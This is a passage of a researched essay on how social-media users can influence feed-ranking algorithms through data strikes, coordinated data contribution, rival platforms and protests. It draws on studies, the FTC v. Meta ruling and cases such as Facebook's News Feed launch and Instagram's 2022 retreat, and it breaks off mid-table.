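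A strike would be harder to carry out on a social feed. People can stop rating films and still watch them, but feed models also learn from how long a person looks at each post, so anyone who reads the feed while logged in supplies data. The experiment also assumes that companies delete past data and retrain their models without it. Past protests called strikes were of a different kind. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 users' strike against the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and quotes a list of demands to Facebook that included raising its minimum age from 13 to 16.

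Users can also give their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated a small company that receives data from some of a large company's users. With data from 20% of those users, the small company's models got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance in all four tasks, and in some cases data from 5% was enough to get halfway. Extra data helps a company far more when it has almost none to begin with. Better recommendations would make the competitor more attractive and so strengthen users' threat to leave, although they would not bring users' friends to the new platform.

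### Acting together on the ranking

Users can coordinate the data they supply instead of withholding it, a strategy researchers call algorithmic collective action. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied fans who try to promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists, from which a streaming service's model learns what to recommend next. Putting the song at the same early position in every playlist achieved almost nothing. The best method for small groups was to put it straight after the least popular song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that song, so one example can be enough for the model to learn what should follow it.

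With this method, fans who controlled 0.025% of the playlists, about 245 out of 980,000, got the song recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the playlists would suggest. It was then recommended for about 0.6% of new playlists, roughly 40 times the rate for an average song that was equally common in the training data. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before songs that were popular among their own members. At 2% of playlists, this got the song recommended for about one playlist in five. The quality of other recommendations hardly fell. The fans needed to know which songs were rare, and when they had to estimate this from public streaming counts, a group with 0.1% of playlists got about half the effect.

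In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) examined a larger kind of action, in which people with mainstream tastes help those with unusual ones. Their theory covers systems that infer one person's taste from other people's behaviour. These systems detect the strongest patterns in a large table of users and items, but miss weaker ones when data is limited.

Suppose 90 readers like the same 10 popular books, 10 other readers like only one obscure book, and each reader gives each liked book a score of 1. The strength of each pattern (its singular value, in matrix algebra) is the square root of the product of the number of readers and the number of books, which is 30 for the popular books and about 3.2 for the obscure one. If the system can detect only patterns stronger than 4, it misses the weaker pattern and offers the ten readers popular books. If 45 of the 90 readers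 also give the obscure book a score of 0.8, the weaker pattern rises to about 4.9, so the system detects it and recommends the obscure book to the ten readers. The 45 still score the popular books higher, so their own recommendations stay the same. If they had exaggerated and given the obscure book more than 1, the system would have started recommending it to them as well.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model to recommend books, using data from the book site Goodreads. They chose ten little-read young-adult authors. When the alternatives were popular books, the model recommended these authors' books to readers who had wanted them 7% to 58% of the time, depending on the author. The researchers then altered the data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each added one of the ten authors' new books to their shelf and responded to an older one. The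 rate rose to between 90% and 100%, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. The test included only 10 to 26 interested readers per author, and the researchers did not try a group smaller than 80%, though they expect one would work.

This kind of action also benefits the platform, because its recommendations improve and people engage with more items. Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a company need not redesign its system to prevent such protests, even though the participants see them as resistance. Users can therefore get a different result without any concession from the company, but the method gives them no leverage over a change that the company profits from at their expense.

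Groups can also weaken each other's efforts. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 10, 20 or 50 users of a film recommender. Each group gave ten chosen films either the highest or the lowest rating. Group size mattered most. When one group promoted films and another tried to push different films down, both did worse than they would have alone, even when the researchers chose groups with tastes as far apart as possible.

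All these simulations assume that the group has already agreed what to do. In MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), the researcher Ali Alkhatib doubts that such agreement is easy, because people who use a service for a few seconds at a time hardly see themselves as a community. Some users do organise informally. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people, and 32 had responded to posts, or avoided responding, to influence what other people saw.

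The largest organised groups are fans. Zhang (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years studying 43 core fans who teach millions of others how platforms' algorithms work and direct their efforts to influence those algorithms. Fans have the lasting shared attachment that Alkhatib thinks is missing. When that attachment is to a performer, their work makes the performer more visible and more valuable to the platform, so the ordinary users who are best at acting together may increase a star's leverage more than their own.

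## What a rival platform changes

A user's threat to leave is stronger when there is a good alternative. In the earlier example of a redesigned platform, a better rival lowers the share of a user's contacts who have to move before moving is worthwhile, so the company has more reason to listen to complaints. But the company may also respond by copying the rival. If the rival is attracting users with what the complainers dislike, competition makes their position worse.

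### Young platforms and dominant ones

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues in *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* (2025) that users lose power as a platform grows. A new platform is worth little without its users, who can easily go to a similar site, so its managers give way quickly when users revolt. Once the platform dominates, lock-in makes their threat to leave much less credible. Meanwhile, businesses and governments gain influence, because an advertising boycott, a lawsuit or a new law can still hurt the company. Users then do better to lobby advertisers and politicians, but they have to compete with everyone else the platform affects.

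Steinsson turns this into three hypotheses. A platform responds more to users in its early years, and more to businesses and states as it becomes more important to society and the economy. But users who win formal rights early keep their influence, because those rights make it harder for the company to go back on its word and give users a ready way to organise. He presents these as tendencies and limits them to platforms that operate in democratic countries, want to grow, and get their content free from users.

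Wikipedia's editors won the largest concessions. In February 2002 an influential editor of the Spanish edition, who feared that co-founder Jimmy Wales would allow advertising, used Wikipedia's free software to set up a rival encyclopedia and took most of the core Spanish editors with him. Six months later the rival had about six times as many entries as the Spanish edition. Wales then committed Wikipedia to carrying no advertisements, and the editors came back. Over the following years they also took over his power to settle disputes. When he deleted sexual images in 2010 without consulting them, about 75% of voters supported stripping him of his powers, and he gave up nearly all that remained. Two groups of conservatives who founded their own encyclopedias in 2006 had no such success, because Wikipedia was already large and they were newcomers who could not bring its leading editors with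 them.

Facebook's users won early concessions but no lasting rights. In 2007 the company withdrew Beacon, which showed people's friends what they had bought on other websites, less than a month after launching it. In later years it responded mainly to outsiders. When businesses boycotted it over hate speech in 2020, it quickly widened its ban on such speech, with exceptions for prominent politicians. Reddit behaved similarly in 2011, when it closed a forum for sexualised pictures of underage girls less than two weeks after a CNN report. Users had already argued about the forum, and Reddit left copies of it open after reporters stopped covering the story.

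Steinsson followed each of his four platforms (the fourth is Digg) through its whole life, using archived pages, news reports and, for Facebook, internal messages released in lawsuits. He also counted changes that managers avoided because they expected trouble, so the study includes some changes that never launched. This method can show why managers gave way in a particular case, but not how often platforms do so, because he chose four important and varied cases rather than a random sample.

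The cases also don't separate several possible explanations. As Facebook aged, it gained a billion users, sold shares to the public and beat Myspace, its main competitor, and any of these could have made it less responsive. Digg fits the theory less well than the other three. By May 2010 Reddit already had more visitors than Digg (9.2 million against 7.3 million), and Digg's top users had criticised the redesign when they tested it. Under the theory, a platform that exposed to competition should have listened, but Digg went ahead with the redesign and lost users. Steinsson's account explains why ignoring users was dangerous for Digg, but managers may not notice such a danger.

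### Facebook and Google+ in 2011

Facebook's response to Google+ helps separate the effect of a rival from the effects of age and size, because Facebook was already dominant when Google+ appeared. At the end of 2011, Facebook had 156 million active users in the United States, who spent an average of 441 minutes a month on it. Myspace had 27 million, who spent an average of 10 minutes. These figures come from an antitrust complaint published by the California Attorney General. According to Midpage (2021), 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam filed the complaint in December 2020.

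Google opened Google+ to the public on 28 June 2011. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that "for the first time, we have real competition and consumers have real choice". Facebook was then planning to stop people from "untagging" themselves, or removing labels that others had used to identify them in photographs. One executive told colleagues that this was "a time to AVOID controversy", because everyone was comparing Facebook with Google+, and advised them to hold back sensitive changes until the comparisons died down. Facebook dropped the plan and scaled back several others. Another executive's list of urgent priorities included launching a new product every week and making the site faster and more stable.

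By early 2012 Facebook could see that Google+ was failing. People had signed up but used it little, and Facebook's research found that they had trouble persuading friends to join. That November Facebook proposed abolishing its user votes. Steinsson links the two events, and the timing is consistent with that. But Facebook may have seen no further use for the votes, since with a billion users it had become nearly impossible to make them binding.

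The untagging episode is better evidence, because the executives wrote down their reason at the time. However, the states' lawyers chose the quotations, and a judge dismissed their suit in 2021, so the claims were never tested at trial. The episode also concerned privacy, not feed ranking. It shows that a large company gave up a change before most users had heard of it, because it feared an unflattering comparison. The effect outlasted the rival, since people can still remove tags from photographs on Facebook.

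Facebook also responded to rivals in ways that gave its users nothing. It restricted apps that helped people move their Facebook contacts to Google+, a step one employee called "anti user". In April 2012 it agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion. When the chief financial officer asked whether the aim was to neutralise a competitor or to improve Facebook's own service, Mark Zuckerberg said it was a combination of the two, and added that "what we're really buying is time". In the terms of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a company that wants to keep its users can offer them something better, or it can lower E by buying the alternatives or making them harder to reach.

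### TikTok and recommended video

TikTok, which entered the United States in 2018, pushed Facebook and Instagram in the opposite direction. The fullest account is *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia's judgment in an antitrust case against Facebook's owner. An algorithm fills TikTok's main feed with videos it predicts will interest the user, whoever made them, and people spend more than 70% of their time in the app on that feed. By 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it. Young adults had cut their time on Meta's apps by 11% in eighteen months.

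Meta copied TikTok by adding Reels, short videos that the system recommends from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. YouTube added a similar product called Shorts, and TikTok told Australian regulators that the three were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Reels carried fewer advertisements than the rest of the feed, so the switch cost Meta money in the short term. Meta's response also included the full-screen posts and strangers' videos that Instagram's users protested against in 2022, although in other markets a company accepting lower returns to keep its customers would look like competition working well.

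The game shows how a rival can weaken users who complain. Suppose a group that dislikes recommended videos is worth $12 million a month to a platform and would leave if the platform added them, and that adding them would earn $10 million a month. L is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, so the platform gives in when the group complains. Now a video app begins to attract other users, worth $20 million a month, whom the platform can keep only by adding the videos. Adding them is now worth $30 million a month, so L falls to 0.4 and the platform ignores the group, even though nothing has changed for its members, who would still gain by leaving.

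Google+ and TikTok competed with Facebook in different ways. Switching to Google+ meant moving one's friends to a new network, a deliberate choice that people made by comparing the two services, with help from journalists. Facebook therefore had to worry about its reputation on matters like privacy. People didn't have to leave Facebook to use TikTok. They kept both apps, and Facebook lost time when they opened TikTok in a spare moment. A company in that position will copy whatever holds attention, even if users say in surveys that they want something else. A rival therefore strengthens complaints when people choose between platforms based on what they complain about. When platforms compete for time, complaints gain force only if what users ask for would also keep them watching.

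### What the court found in FTC v. Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for keeping up with friends and family. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market and that Meta did not hold a monopoly. He put Meta's share of time spent on these apps below 50%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*, but withheld the exact figure.

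He relied most on an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and measured their phone use for four weeks. For another four weeks he paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two thirds. He then compared each app's share of the freed time with its earlier share of their phone time. A ratio of 1 means that the app got only its usual share, and a higher ratio means that people treated it as a replacement.

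| App that gained time | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

People who want to cut back on Facebook evidently have alternatives, so partial exit is realistic. But the closest replacement was Instagram, and a user who switches to it remains Meta's customer. The other apps in the table would also be poor substitutes for someone who left because of recommended video, since two of the three are best known for it. The payments also imitated a higher price, so they don't show where people would go if Facebook changed its ranking in a way they disliked.

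The judgment also documents a decline in the time people spend on friends' posts. In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Friends' original posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's. In two years, the share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram.

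The FTC took this as a sign that Meta, with no real competitor, had let its apps get worse. Boasberg disagreed. He found that people were posting less in public and sending more private messages, and he cited an internal Instagram presentation that described the shortage of friends' posts as the cause and ranking as an unlikely one. Friend lists had also filled up with people whom users no longer knew well. When Facebook showed some people 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, the time they spent barely changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the people who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app.

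The experiment with friends' content is a weak test. If friends supply 15% of the posts, 20% more of them brings the figure to only 18%, so the result is little evidence about a feed made up mostly of friends' posts. Meta may also have partly caused the shortage of those posts, because people have less reason to post when fewer friends see what they share. Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the apps as they were ten years earlier, but he left open whether more competition would have produced better apps than today's. He ruled on whether Meta is a monopolist now under antitrust law, and he measured quality largely by use, which is the measure that a company competing for people's time would choose.

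The FTC could seek an injunction only against present or imminent violations, so evidence of Meta's past power was not enough, as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains. Boasberg accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may have formed a separate market when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, soon after the Google+ episode. The FTC appealed in January 2026, and one of its officials told reporters that judging Meta only by its position at the time of trial was a fundamental error, according to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*. In August Meta repeated the figures on friends' posts to the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). On 6 October MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the agency was still asking the court to reinstate the suit.

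### Threads and Bluesky

The contest between Threads and Bluesky resembles the one with Google+, because Bluesky offers users more control over what they see. Users can read posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order, or choose from thousands of feeds that other users have built. Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, began with a feed full of recommended posts, and many users asked to see more from the accounts they followed.

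Bluesky grew rapidly after the American presidential election in November 2024 and passed 20 million accounts that month. In the same weeks Threads began offering custom feeds of its own. On 21 November Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram and Threads, announced that Threads would rank posts from followed accounts higher and show fewer recommended ones. The timing suggests a response to Bluesky, although users had been asking for the change for more than a year and Meta may already have planned some of it.

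Threads had about 275 million monthly users at the time, so Bluesky was not about to take most of them. But the two were competing for people leaving X, who had reason to compare them before settling on one. Threads was also only sixteen months old, so Steinsson's theory would predict the same concession, and we can't separate the two explanations with this one case.

By 2026 Threads was many times larger than Bluesky, and the two still offered different kinds of control. Bluesky users can replace the ranking with another one. Dear Algo, a feature Threads introduced in February 2026, lets people post a request for more or less of a subject and adjusts their own feed to match, but Meta keeps control of the ranking formula. If Steinsson is right, Threads will have less reason to make concessions on the formula as its lead grows.

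### Competition that comforts the incumbent

Hirschman saw a further danger in weak rivals. A poor performer may welcome a competitor that takes away its most demanding customers. In his example, the post office benefited in this way when people in a hurry turned to the telephone. Suppose a platform has 100,000 users who each bring in $1 a month, and a ranking change would earn it $5,000 a month. Of these users, 5,000 care a great deal about the feed, and four in five of those who stay will protest. If more than 3,000 people protest, the press will notice and the platform will lose $6,000 a month in advertising until it reverses the change. A small rival would attract 2,000 of the demanding users. A strong one would attract all 5,000 and 3,000 other users.

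| | No rival | Small rival | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who leave | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Users who protest | 4,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Gain from the change | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Income lost with the users who leave | $0 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Advertising lost to the protest | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Result of keeping the change** | **−$1,000** | **+$3,000** | **−$3,000** |

The company withdraws the change if it has no rival, because the protest would do too much damage, or if it has a strong rival, because too many users would leave. It keeps the change only when the rival is good enough to attract the critics but no one else. A few thousand people are then happier on the rival platform, while the 98,000 who remain have lost the people who would have protested on their behalf.

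Departures to Bluesky seem to have weakened complaints about X's ranking. In a mostly left-leaning group of scholars, the most prominent were the most likely to open Bluesky accounts, and the people Jeong and colleagues tracked to Bluesky in 2023 did most of their writing there. When Nate Silver complained in April 2026 that X's ranking favoured right-leaning accounts, many of the people who would have taken up his complaint had left or gone quiet, and X dismissed it. X did fix the feeds of crypto posters, who had stayed and kept complaining.

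The order of events weakens this reading. Many critics left because of what Musk had already done with the platform, so their absence can't explain why he first ignored them. At most, it made it easier to keep ignoring them. The repair for the crypto posters also increased use of the site, so X had a reason to make it regardless of who had left. And Musk has been unusually willing to lose money over such disputes. When advertisers withdrew after he took over, X sued several of them in 2024. Steinsson would not expect a large platform to sue businesses that can hurt it. An owner willing to sue his advertisers could probably ignore his critics even if they had no rival platform to join.

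In Hirschman's example, the telephone eased pressure on the post office by drawing away customers who might have complained. A rival platform should also ease that pressure less when users multi-home, meaning they use both platforms. Most people who joined other platforms kept their X accounts, so they could still complain there, and their threat to leave was more credible. But many seem to have put their effort into the new platform instead.

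## When usage data contradict the complaints

When people complain about a platform but keep using it, its managers have conflicting evidence, and they usually act on the usage figures. Facebook's launch of its News Feed in 2006 did much to establish this habit in the industry.

### Facebook's News Feed in 2006

Until September 2006, Facebook members had to visit a friend's profile page to see what that friend was doing. News Feed gathered friends' new photographs, comments and changes of relationship status into a single list. According to Fortune (2016), a team of three built it in about nine months. It went live on 5 September, and members could not choose whether to get it.

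Protest groups formed on Facebook within hours. Arrington (2006), in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies*, relayed a reader's report that one of them had nearly 100,000 members in less than a day. Teller reported in *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent* that it had more than 744,000 by the following week, or about one in twelve of Facebook's just over 9 million members.

Ben Parr, the student who founded the group, wrote that very few people wanted everyone to learn automatically what they had updated, according to Internet News' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes*. Facebook's staff were frustrated because the feed showed friends only what they could already find on profile pages. Mark Zuckerberg's first reply began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." Three days after the launch he wrote "We really messed this one up" and announced new privacy settings. These let users stop the feed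 from announcing that they had added a friend, left a group or commented on a photograph, according to Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem*. The information stayed on their profiles, and Facebook kept the feed.

Facebook kept its News Feed because people used the site more. In an interview in Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, the journalist Casey Newton told Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that Facebook's data had shown people spending much more time on the site even as they complained about it. Newton called the decision to keep the feed one of the most important in the company's history, and Mosseri agreed that it had parallels with Instagram's position in 2022.

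Managers understandably drew a strong lesson from the News Feed protest. Zuckerberg recalled ten years later that about a million people had joined a group threatening to quit, according to domain-b's *One million threatened to quit Facebook when News Feed appeared* (2016), and by then every major social app had its own feed. If Facebook had given in to the protesters, it would have lost its most valuable invention. But News Feed was also responsible for much of the protest's size. When a student joined a protest group, the feed told the student's friends and gave them a link to join too, according to Saylor Academy's textbook. Joining took one click (c in Clark, Golder and Golder's game was close to zero), so the group's membership was a poor guide to how many people would leave.

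Still, the case supports a narrower conclusion than the one managers drew. The privacy settings arrived within three days, so use rose after a concession, and nobody knows how people would have behaved without it. Students had also just returned to university, and later that month Facebook opened to the general public, which would have increased total use with or without a feed. Some people did leave. Pepperdine Graphic, a student newspaper, quoted one who had stopped using Facebook out of frustration, and The Dartmouth (2006) reported that some students had gone back to BlitzMail, the college's email system. Such losses are hard to see on a fast-growing site. Because the complaint was about privacy, a student who minded 300 people learning of a break-up at once might well have spent longer than before reading about other people's break-ups.

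### Why both can be accurate

Some dislike is a reaction to novelty, and it fades. Mosseri compared a redesign to rearranging somebody's desk without telling them. The owner is angry and slower for a while, then learns where things are. A company can test this explanation by following the same users for several months, or by looking at new users who never knew the old version. It can't rely on complaints dying down, because that also happens when the people who minded most have left or given up. Snapchat's daily users were still falling in the spring of 2018, months after the redesign reached them.

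The protesters may also be a minority. If a tenth of users dislike a change and cut their time by 30%, while the other nine tenths quite like it and spend 5% more, total time rises by 1.5%. The company can't see from the average that a tenth of its users are worse off. It would have to choose to compare groups of users.

People may also keep using a platform they dislike because they are locked in. The students who would have paid to have TikTok switched off for everyone kept using it while others did. Cooper and Arnao argue that a dominant platform can keep nearly everyone without giving them a good experience, and that some people who would enjoy a differently designed service use none at all because the available ones are so alike. But lock-in explains only why use doesn't fall after an unpopular change. When use rises, as it did at Facebook, there must be another cause as well.

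When users complain about a ranking change but use the feed more, they may enjoy the change more than they admit, or they may find it harder to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the second case. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl so they can stop eating.

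### A model of using more and enjoying it less

The model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks about the whole visit. The model treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants.

While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth v to it on average, and reading the post takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, so it wants to read 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each.

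Then it has had enough, but the user may not be able to stop. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The user leaves only when a post fails to have this effect. On average that adds p ÷ (1 − p) unwanted posts, each of which costs W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Adding the two parts of the visit gives

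length of visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p).

The user has realistic expectations of how visits turn out and stays away if the value is negative. The table uses invented numbers (v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9) and varies only p.

| p | Posts the user wants | Unwanted posts | Length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
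| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 | User stays away |

As the platform makes its content harder to stop consuming, visits become half again as long while their value to the user falls to zero. If the platform goes slightly further, the user quits. Someone who tracked only visit length would see steady improvement and then a sudden, unexplained loss. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

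Better content can have the same effect on the length of a visit. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.933, the user wants 15 posts, reads 15 and gains 7.5. The company sees a 15-post visit in either case. It would learn from a complaint which case it was in, if it took the complaint seriously.

A gripping video may also be a good one, so moreish content is not always bad for people. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the user does best at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 6. But visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.9, where the user reads 18 or 19 posts and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a platform can go wrong without appealing to impulse, by choosing content that holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

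The company in this model tries to please its users but mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. To catch this mistake, it could survey people after visits to see whether long visits leave them more satisfied than short ones. It could also insert reminders to take a break, since a reader who leaves at the first reminder was probably reading on impulse. Cooper and Arnao note that platforms do run surveys but give far more weight to predicted engagement, for which they have much more data.

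The model shows what could happen, but its numbers are not measurements. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, provides an estimate based on a randomised experiment. People paid to use social media less for a time still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. People who could limit their own future screen time cut their use substantially, which suggests that they had trouble controlling it. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on their economic model as well as on the experiment, but even half of it would make time spent a doubtful guide to what people want.

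### What an A/B test can miss

Companies usually compare two rankings with an A/B test that lasts a few weeks. Departures build up slowly, so a company relying on a short test can approve a change that will shrink the platform.

Suppose a new ranking raises the time each user spends by 2% but also raises the share of users who leave each year from 5% to 8%. The company tries it on 100,000 people and compares them with 100,000 others who keep the old ranking. Users leave at a steady rate through the year.

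| | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per remaining user | 100 | 102 | +2% |
| Users left after two weeks | 99,803 | 99,680 | −0.1% |
| Total time after two weeks | | | +1.9% |
| Users left after a year | 95,000 | 92,000 | −3.2% |
| Total time after a year | | | −1.2% |

After two weeks the new ranking looks like a clear success. Its advantage disappears after a little over seven months, and by the end of the second year total time is about 4% lower than it would have been under the old ranking. A manager who added up all the time spent in the first year would still find a gain of 0.4%, because the good months came first.

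A careful analyst could notice the problem earlier. In two weeks the new ranking loses 320 people and the old one 197, a gap too large to be chance. But a test with 5,000 people in each group would show 16 departures against 10, a gap that could be chance. People who leave also rarely close their accounts. They stop opening the app, so for the first two weeks they look the same as people on holiday.

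Tracking time per active user makes usage data more misleading, because users who leave drop out of the average. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the users in the table have values of W spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, so that some have better things to do than others. With p = 0, they all visit and read 10 posts each. With p = 0.75, only 65% visit, but each visitor reads 13 posts. Time per visitor rises by 30%, while total time falls by 15%.

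Even a long test can mislead if its two groups affect each other. Suppose a new ranking replaces some friends' posts with strangers' videos. People who get it spend 1% more time in the app because the videos are entertaining, but they write 10% fewer replies to their friends. Everyone spends 0.2% less time in the app for each 1% drop in the replies they receive. If half of all users get the new ranking, and their friends are spread evenly over both groups, everyone receives 5% fewer replies and spends 1% less time. Because this loss is the same in both groups, the test shows only the 1% gain from the videos. When the company gives the new ranking to all its users, replies fall by 10%, which cuts time spent by 2% and leaves a net loss of 1% after the gain from the videos.

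Companies can reduce this error by giving the new version to whole countries or whole circles of friends, so that people interact mostly with others who have the same version. The experiment with friends' posts that Meta cited in its antitrust case may have the same error, because few of the participants' friends would have gained enough extra readers to start posting more.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

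Users who dislike a ranking often ask to see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, as signers of the 2016 Instagram petition did. Experiments have consistently found that people spend less time on such feeds. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and in November 2021 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users can design for themselves. The gap lasted for years, so it can't be a passing reaction to novelty.

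*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 American election. The researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one and followed them for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. *Bonsai* puts the fall in Meta's experiments of that year at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Those on the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

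Losing 10% or 20% of use gives a company a strong reason to refuse a chronological feed, and the trial also found drawbacks for users. But the trial measured what people did when researchers changed their feed, so it doesn't show whether they regretted spending less time there. In the model, a visit that shrinks from 15 posts to 10 may leave the user worse off or better off.

One experiment did ask people what they thought of the posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They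 mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see others like it.

People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between an average tweet and one that beats 52% of the others. But they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, roughly the level of a tweet that beats only 43% of the others. The political tweets it picked were also much angrier, and readers felt angrier after reading them. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for politics, people were spending time on a selection they said they liked less.

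Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore make their feeds more one-sided. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. The effect on overall ratings was also small, and people did not, on the whole, prefer the chronological feed, which is evidence against a popular complaint.

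More recently, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that the direction of the switch matters. They randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their opinions became more conservative. These effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed.

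*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which simulates the opposite switch, describes the trial's effect on engagement as mild and not statistically significant. The two accounts are compatible if turning the algorithm on changes people more than turning it off. In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed lowered retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the months studied. The simulation covered only accounts that people had already retweeted, so it left out the new discoveries that a recommendation system is meant to provide.

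An algorithm also influences whom people follow, as Milli and colleagues note, and a chronological feed shows whatever those accounts post. Someone who protests for years and gets the chronological feed back may still see accounts that the algorithm introduced. A short trial of that feed would then understate how much the two rankings originally differed.

The companies own most of the data on these questions, which gives them an advantage in any argument with their users, but outsiders have begun to run their own tests. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, developed a way to reorder people's feeds on X as they read, without the platform's help. They used it in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a language model to identify hostile partisan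 posts. Outsiders can use this method to check a company's claim that a different ranking would make things worse, although only for the people who volunteer.

### Instagram's retreat in July 2022

In the summer of 2022, Instagram was testing a full-screen feed, similar to TikTok's, that showed one photo or video at a time. Only a small percentage of users had it, but everyone was seeing more video and more recommended posts. Photographers and other users spread a meme that read "Make Instagram Instagram again", and a petition with the same slogan gathered well over 100,000 signatures.

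On Monday 25 July, Kylie Jenner and her sister Kim Kardashian shared the meme. Jenner had 360 million followers (Botros, 2022, *Instagram’s CEO knows you and Kylie Jenner are not happy*). Mosseri posted a video the next day to explain the changes, and users received it badly. Fortune (2022) quoted one who felt he now had two TikTok apps on his phone and that TikTok was far better at choosing things he wanted to see.

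On Wednesday Meta reported the first fall in quarterly revenue in its history. Zuckerberg said that recommended posts made up about 15% of what people saw on Facebook, and more than that on Instagram, and would reach about 30% by the end of 2023. In an interview with Platformer that afternoon, published on Thursday, Mosseri said Instagram would phase out the full-screen test within one to two weeks. It would also show fewer recommended posts while it worked on choosing better ones, though he would not say how many fewer.

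He confirmed that people were frustrated with the full-screen design and that "the usage data isn’t great". He also separated the protest into four complaints, and Instagram treated them differently.

| Complaint | What Mosseri said about it | What Instagram did |
|---|---|---|
| The full-screen design | Testers disliked it and usage was poor | Ended the test |
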